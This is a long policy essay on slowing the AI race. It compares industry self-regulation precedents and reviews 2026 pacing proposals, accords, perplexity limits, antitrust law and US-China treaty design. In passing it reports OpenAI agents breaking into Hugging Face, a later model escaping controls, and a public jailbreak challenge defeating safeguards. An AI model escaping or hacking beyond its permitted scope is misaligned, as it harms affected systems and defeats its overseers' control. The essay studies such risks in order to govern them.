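The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on October 4, 1957. The satellite hurt nobody, and Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett of the US Navy dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." But many Americans reasoned that a country able to launch a satellite could also send a nuclear warhead across the world. The Soviet hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August had alarmed them less.

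Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into education. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, had tripled. The United States and the Soviet Union competed harder at first and negotiated arms control treaties only later.

People learned from Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Rana Plaza that an industry was dangerous, and Americans learned from Sputnik that a rival was ahead. An AI incident could show both at once, much as a lab's warning does in Ding's model. If a Chinese system broke into an American company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington might well pay more attention to the system's capability than to the accident.

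### What went with lasting change

| | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Rana Plaza | Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to response | Under nine months | Almost five years in the US | Three weeks | Under a year |
| Who was bound | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the trade association | Brands that signed | Nobody |
| Who checked | INPO and the NRC | The companies themselves, with outside auditors from 2005 | Independent engineers | Nobody |
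| What a violator could lose | Cheaper insurance, executives' jobs, permission to operate | Membership, though the US association had expelled nobody by 2000 | Money, through arbitration | Nothing |
| Measured result | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | No clear benefit for pollution, probably fewer accidents | 81 percent of repairs complete on average | Research foundation's budget tripled |

Responsible Care has lasted as long as many binding agreements, so survival alone is a poor test of success. INPO and the Accord are the two cases where companies accepted outside checks and risked losing something that mattered to them. In both, part of the penalty came from someone who was not a competitor. The NRC could close a reactor, and the unions could take a brand to a tribunal. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* presents King's similar view that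 effective programs combine outside coercion with impartial checks.

In terms of the two-firm example, both arrangements turned a shared harm into a private penalty. A nuclear operator already had reason to fear an accident at another company's plant, but that fear did not make its own plant safer. A bad grade from INPO, however, threatened only the operator that received it. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 has no comparable penalty, so it is more like the early Responsible Care program.

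Publishing inspection results seems to have mattered less, because both INPO, which keeps its grades secret, and the Accord, which publishes its reports, have enforced their standards. Secrecy may help employees speak freely to inspectors, but the public must then rely on a regulator that knows what the inspectors found.

Offshore drilling offers further evidence for binding rules, because many of the same companies work under different regulators. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, Britain required operators to make a safety case. The American oil industry's main trade group resisted a comparable requirement for years, and the US government announced one only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. The National Commission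 attributes the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture, though other differences between the regions may also have contributed.

### How far the comparison holds

People remember these cases because reform followed them. Between 1996 and 2009, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of a well, and the United States still did not require the safety systems that Britain had. A list of famous disasters leaves out most accidents that did not lead to reform, so it makes reform look more common than it is.

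Reform can also be too narrow. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a new law and Exxon overhauled its safety management. But the National Commission found that government and industry did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, where the next major spill occurred. OpenAI had a similar problem within months of its July breach, when a second model escaped despite the controls the company had since added.

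Nuclear operators also had less reason to compete. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's research on INPO, note that nuclear power had fewer companies than chemicals and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility could lend an engineer to a struggling plant in another state without helping a rival take its customers, whereas an AI developer that lent a researcher to a competitor might be giving away its best ideas.

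Clothing brands do compete for the same customers, which makes the Accord a better precedent in this respect. But no brand could gain lasting dominance of the industry by leaving its suppliers' buildings unsafe for another year. Some AI developers believe a short lead could be decisive, so they would demand much stronger assurance that their competitors were also holding back.

AI products also change much faster than factories or reactors. A factory that installs fire doors usually still has them at the next inspection, and reactors run for decades. A new AI model can have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, and the next one may follow within weeks. INPO took nine years to establish its authority at Peach Bottom. If AI developers were inspected every two years, as INPO inspects nuclear plants, a developer could train, sell and replace several models between visits.

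## Safety agreements among AI companies

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of rival AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main worry was automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they wanted the option to slow down but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

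The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who also quotes an estimate of the share of staff who signed:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees (approximate) |
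|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, so they are rough and probably include many people who don't work on AI research. The share was much higher among senior researchers. The letter was also less of a staff revolt than it looks. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, both it and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

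Nate Soares thought the wording was too soft because it mentioned "emerging risks" but not that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or when to act. The vagueness also meant that the signatories had not agreed on what would justify a slowdown or what any company would then have to do.

### An early design for a joint pause

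Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed answers to those questions three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyze the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
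5. They resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes coordinated pausing from OpenAI's pauses in 2026. If two companies stop for the same three months, neither gains on the other. The step also addresses the problem in Ding's model, where a rival infers from a lab's warning that the lab is ahead, and speeds up. Under coordinated pausing, the rival would have to stop after the same warning. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so a scheme like this might have halted similar work at Anthropic and Google in July.

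However, a developer that finds a danger would have to stop its own work as well as everyone else's, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. A developer that is behind might exaggerate a failure in order to delay the leader. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. These problems are worst in the first, where pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of every participating developer, so no developer decides whether its own model has failed. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing.

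An agreement of this kind needs a clear trigger, an independent checker and a penalty for breaking it if it is to change what a developer expects to gain from racing. It also needs a way to deal with developers that never signed. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has a clearer trigger than anything the companies adopted in 2026, and its third version has a good checker. The consequences of a breach depend on the version, ranging from bad publicity to whatever penalty a legislature chooses.

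### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face breach. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

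This is evidence that the breach changed how a rival's chief executive talked about the danger, and perhaps what he believed. In terms of the two-firm example, he was saying that h was larger than he had thought. But the breach did not by itself change what Anthropic did, since the company released a record-setting model eight weeks later.

The plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Government supervisors already work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step whether or not anyone else followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would seek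 an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

The leaders of three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Berkowitz reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*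 (2026).

The endorsements could raise q, each firm's confidence that its rivals will hold back, but probably not by much. The four men gave up nothing by saying that everyone should slow down, and none of them named a speed. The promise to embed evaluators means more because it would make it harder to race in secret, which Fudenberg and Koh found to be one of the main threats to pacing. But the first step gives the evaluators a duty to check and report, not the power to stop a training run.

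### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, responded that evening by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, according to Berkowitz.

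The dare would be a fair test of sincerity if a company had little to lose by slowing down alone. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm can sincerely want mutual restraint and still refuse to go first, and the same is true in an assurance game if the firm distrusts its rival. A company that kept racing after such an essay might therefore be sincere, but a bluffing company would behave the same way. Outsiders have to look at what each company does when restraint means giving something up, or when nobody is asking it to act alone.

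That evidence is mixed. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation to address safety, and the company stopped training its best models eight days after the essay appeared, though only because another model had escaped. But Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted binding rules for itself and its rivals would have had reason to support those proposals.

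Amodei answered part of the charge in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace the frontier more generally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and said that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own advantage would be more likely to ask for the opposite, though his company could still benefit commercially if small competitors had to pay for testing.

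Another objection was that the proposal gave the industry too much control over its own speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. This objection is stronger against the second step, where companies would help set their own limits, than against the first, where outsiders would watch them.

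### The White House accord

Self-policing is what the companies got. On September 29 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

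1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

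The layers resemble the way large companies audit their finances. Before the July breach, different teams at OpenAI each saw only part of the problem. A board committee that received reports from all of those teams might have recognized the whole problem.

The accord is much weaker as a way to slow a race. No test result or accident obliges a company to stop training, and there is no penalty for a breach. The outside auditor provides a real check, but the company would normally choose and pay it, as companies do with financial auditors. All six signatories are American, and Nvidia sells chips to the others. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This may be the most useful part, since they could use the meetings to agree on when a company must stop training.

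The signatories and the administration disagreed about what should follow. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the administration regards the matter as settled, the companies can't expect it to turn their promises into rules.

### Evidence of compliance

Anthropic offers the clearest evidence that a company has acted on these promises. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also said it was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people inside Anthropic, using the company's equipment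 and internal tools.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that METR can publish its conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive details. This rule is reasonable for information that would help an attacker, but Anthropic also counts commercial secrets as sensitive, including how much computing power it uses. A rival would need that information to confirm that Anthropic was pacing. METR could solve this by publishing a conclusion, such as whether Anthropic had stayed within an agreed limit, and keeping the underlying figures private.

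Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled how to pay for them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has less reason than a nonprofit to publish findings that would alarm those clients. The nuclear industry handled a similar conflict by having all the operators fund INPO, which inspected each of them.

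These steps are weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators 17 days before signing and announced the Accenture partnership 11 days before. The steps also concern only the accord's third layer. Outsiders have more trouble judging whether a company's internal auditors and board committee do their jobs. Stronger evidence of the accord's effect would be if a company that had resisted outside scrutiny admitted evaluators because it had signed.

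### Perplexity as a common measure

None of these promises defined how much progress was too much. OpenAI began to address that on November 22 with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. The model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that power, and lower values of either measure mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

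OpenAI published its own figures for an internal set of text (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The last column converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
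| Models in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that most of a model's surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so developers can use perplexity to tell when such abilities are near, even if nobody knows what they will be. The measure also works regardless of how much of the research AI has done. A limit on computing power would be easier to understand, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before crossing a limit.

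Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to staying within a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. That milestone might be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to become less reliable. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Publishing the figures revealed more about OpenAI's position to competitors, so the proposal put the company at some disadvantage.

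OpenAI widened the proposal on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), Altman, Brockman and the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as safety improved and people became more capable. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

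Those gaps matter because the companies' figures aren't yet comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p totaling 90 for each. If the first divides it into 120 tokens and the second into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.60, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second developer. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this. Developers would also need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data, because a model that had memorized the answers would seem to predict them unusually well.

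A limit on perplexity would also leave developers free to improve models after their initial training, by rewarding them for solving problems and giving them more time to reason. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit would have slowed the earlier rise in Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the methods it still allowed. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow progress without stopping it, and an agreement would also need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentioned.

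### The competition law problem

Even a well-designed limit could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without asking whether it had good effects, because such agreements leave customers with less choice or higher prices. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay better models for six months, a court might see it as an agreement to restrict output. Executives who fix prices or output can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

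A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Agreements to delay a technology can also be challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Pollution controls would have protected the public, whereas an AI pact would delay a technology that might harm it, but the companies would be taking a risk if they relied on that difference.

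Altman and Amodei describe the antitrust problem differently, but they can both be right. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, while Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can admit evaluators, publish its perplexity or stop its own training without any agreement with a rival. Companies can usually also share safety research and testing methods if they don't discuss prices or product plans. Antitrust law becomes a difficulty when they jointly decide how fast to develop models or when to release them.

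A law limiting the pace of AI development is probably the legally safest option, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with one another. American law also protects competitors that lobby together for such a law, so the employees who wrote to the government in July took less legal risk than executives would have taken by privately agreeing on a limit. Congress could instead exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law if a federal agency approves them.

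Some existing legal tools might work sooner. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan. A favorable answer would be reassuring but would not stop customers or state governments from suing. A 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later extended to bodies that set standards, can reduce the damages that registered groups face, but it doesn't legalize an agreement to limit output. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and giving participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI, and the president would have to be willing to sponsor one.

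European competition law also bans such agreements, except those that benefit consumers and meet other conditions. An American exemption would not bind European regulators, so companies that sell in both markets would need to comply with both sets of rules.

### What a binding agreement would need

The table applies the four requirements to each proposal.

| Proposal | Trigger | Independent checker | Cost for breach | Developers outside it |
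|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Failed safety test | A shared auditor, in one version | From publicity to legal penalties | Covered only if a law requires it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None yet | None yet | None | Asks for an international effort |
| Embedded evaluators | None | METR and others at Anthropic | Bad publicity | Amodei wants governments to require them |
| White House accord | None | Outside auditor or evaluator | None | Not covered |
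| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measures, with no agreed threshold | None agreed | None agreed | Not settled |

The proposals of 2026 together contain most of the parts of a binding agreement. OpenAI has suggested a trigger, and Anthropic has let in evaluators to check its conduct. The largest missing part is a penalty for breach. Each company could deposit money with a third party, much as Tan suggests, and lose it if the evaluators found that the company had crossed the limit early.

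The size of the deposit would depend on how likely evaluators were to detect a breach. Suppose a month's lead is worth $3 billion, as in the earlier example. If evaluators catch three in four breaches, a deposit of more than $4 billion makes cheating unprofitable. If they catch only one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $30 billion. Anthropic had enough cash for either deposit even before its share offering, but a smaller developer might be able to afford only the smaller one. Giving evaluators better access would therefore make an agreement cheaper to join, because they would catch more breaches. The deposit would work like the arbitration clause that let unions take clothing brands to a tribunal after Rana Plaza, since a company that broke the agreement would lose money whether or not it admitted fault.

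A deposit doesn't constrain a developer that refuses to sign. An American law could bind domestic competitors but not Chinese ones, and Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. The extra time they gain before a competitor catches up equals that lead, however gently they slow down. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of a developer that continues at full speed. If they slow to half speed, it catches up after a year, in which they make six months' worth of progress and gain six months for safety work. If they slow to three-quarters speed, it catches up after two years, and they still gain only six months. To gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for, the companies would need a lead at least that long, or China would have to slow down too.

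## What an international agreement would have to contain

An agreement between the United States and China could slow Chinese developers, which a pact among American companies can't do. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had signed nothing that limited what either country could build.

### Where governments stand

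In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Nobody signed anything on AI guardrails at that meeting (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

The main written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI [super intelligence] incidents." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

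Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the US and China would tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the US had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Hugging Face breach might not have met that standard.

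Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and most of what is known about their understanding on AI comes from officials' later statements. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

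China's official account is more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of guardrails or a rule for military decisions. By comparison, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments recorded the agreement in writing.

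In public, China is more willing than the US to cooperate. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China's position is hard to test while the US refuses, because Beijing risks little by calling for cooperation that Washington has already ruled out.

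Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

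The compact is still a proposal. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China, but the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### The goal

A treaty's goal determines when it should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. The terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. That omission matters little for a ban on biological weapons, which hardly anyone wants to lift. But most governments will eventually want the benefits of more capable AI, and if a treaty has no agreed way to relax its limits, they may have to quit to get those benefits.

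Governments could support the same limit on AI for different reasons. If the goal is to prevent loss of control, the limit can rise once researchers know how to keep more powerful systems under control. If the goal is to preserve the military balance, the same discovery might make the limit more important, because a superintelligence that obeys its owner would be a better weapon. A treaty meant to keep terrorists from using AI would have to deal with open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release.

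The US and China would therefore have to agree on which dangers to prevent. Both governments use the phrase "human control", but it could mean that an officer approves each missile strike or that engineers can shut down a model that is training its successor.

### What to limit

A treaty could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or how developers use and release it.

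Computing power is the easiest of these to express as a number. Finke assumes a treaty that caps it, with the cap rising in steps. But developers can keep improving their models under the cap by finding better data and more efficient methods. If new methods tripled each year what developers get from the same amount of computing, then after two years a training run at the cap would produce a model that once needed nine times as much. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level.

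A limit on capability addresses the danger more directly. It might ban any system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Finke thinks such a limit might never need relaxing, but adds that nobody has yet defined these abilities well enough to stop developers from getting around the definition. A developer might also discover only after training that its model had exceeded the limit. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity avoids that problem because developers can measure perplexity during training, but perplexity is a less direct measure of danger.

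Companies would probably find a limit on deployment easiest to accept, because they could continue their research. But this limit would do the least about the risks that worry them most. It would not have covered the July breach or the September escape, and a developer could still use an unreleased model to build the next model.

A computing cap supported by capability tests seems the most practical combination. Developers would know in advance what they may do, and governments could use the tests to see when the cap had become too loose.

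### Who must join

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with smaller but significant AI capabilities stay out. A smaller group might be enough if it included the countries with frontier developers and those that supply their chips. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, but Beijing considers it part of China and would not accept it as a signatory, so Taiwan's commitments would need some other legal form.

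Which countries join an agreement matters more than how many do. Finke counts 95 signatories to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty began with only the US and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can still weaken a treaty. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both built nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, which would make it more expensive to stay out and harder for an outsider to overtake the members.

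### How to revise the limits

Finke recommends a five-year treaty that creates an organization. During those years, the organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then vote on its proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

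The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what limits would protect it. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster. The limits would apply immediately, and governments would take time to decide when to relax them.

A government that wanted to race could make the treaty expire by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. If the cap instead stayed in place until members agreed to change it, that government would no longer gain from delay, but fewer states might join.

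Finke rates several possible conditions for relaxing a limit:

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defenses have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

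Limits that expire after a fixed period are simple, but developers could spend the last year preparing to rush ahead when they expire. The limits could instead end after a period without incidents, but that would be only weak evidence of safety, because the next generation of models would be more capable than those in use under the cap. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also stage an incident. Incidents could also take a long time to disappear. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

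Progress on safety is the most relevant condition for raising the limit, but it is hard to set a pass mark for it. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its limit too early.

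Five years is also too long to wait before tightening a cap that new methods are making less effective. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every member without a new treaty. An AI treaty would probably need a similar provision, since developers could make a new cap obsolete before some legislatures ratified it.

### How to punish a breach

Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on smaller states, but the US and China can each veto any resolution against themselves.

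The two governments could instead threaten each other's trade. In September they reached a consensus on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times. If the lower tariffs saved exporters 10 percent of the goods' value, canceling them would cost each side's exporters $3 billion a year. In the earlier example, one company gained as much from a one-month lead. Penalties of this size might discourage a late report or a small breach, but a government that expected to win the race would ignore them.

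The other parties could also stop complying, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them to suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach. This resembles the grim trigger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms race once one does. It is a strong threat, but carrying it out would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. A limited response would be safer. If one side exceeded the cap by 20 percent, for example, the other could do the same until the first complied again.

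Some researchers propose a technical penalty. Each government would hold a digital key that the other's data centers needed, and could stop AI development there by withholding it. The violator would suffer the consequences immediately, as with a private penalty. Finke hopes governments will build such a system but doesn't count on it. A government might also hesitate to let a rival switch off computers that its own economy depends on.

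### How a party leaves

Most nuclear arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states. Notice periods vary widely:

| Treaty | Notice | What happened | Growth in AI time horizons over the same period |
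|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 1.8 times |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody has left | 1.8 times |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired | 1.8 times |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The US left in 2002 | 3.2 times |
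| START (1991) | 6 months | Nobody left | 3.2 times |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Nobody has left | 10 times |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 | About 100 times |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

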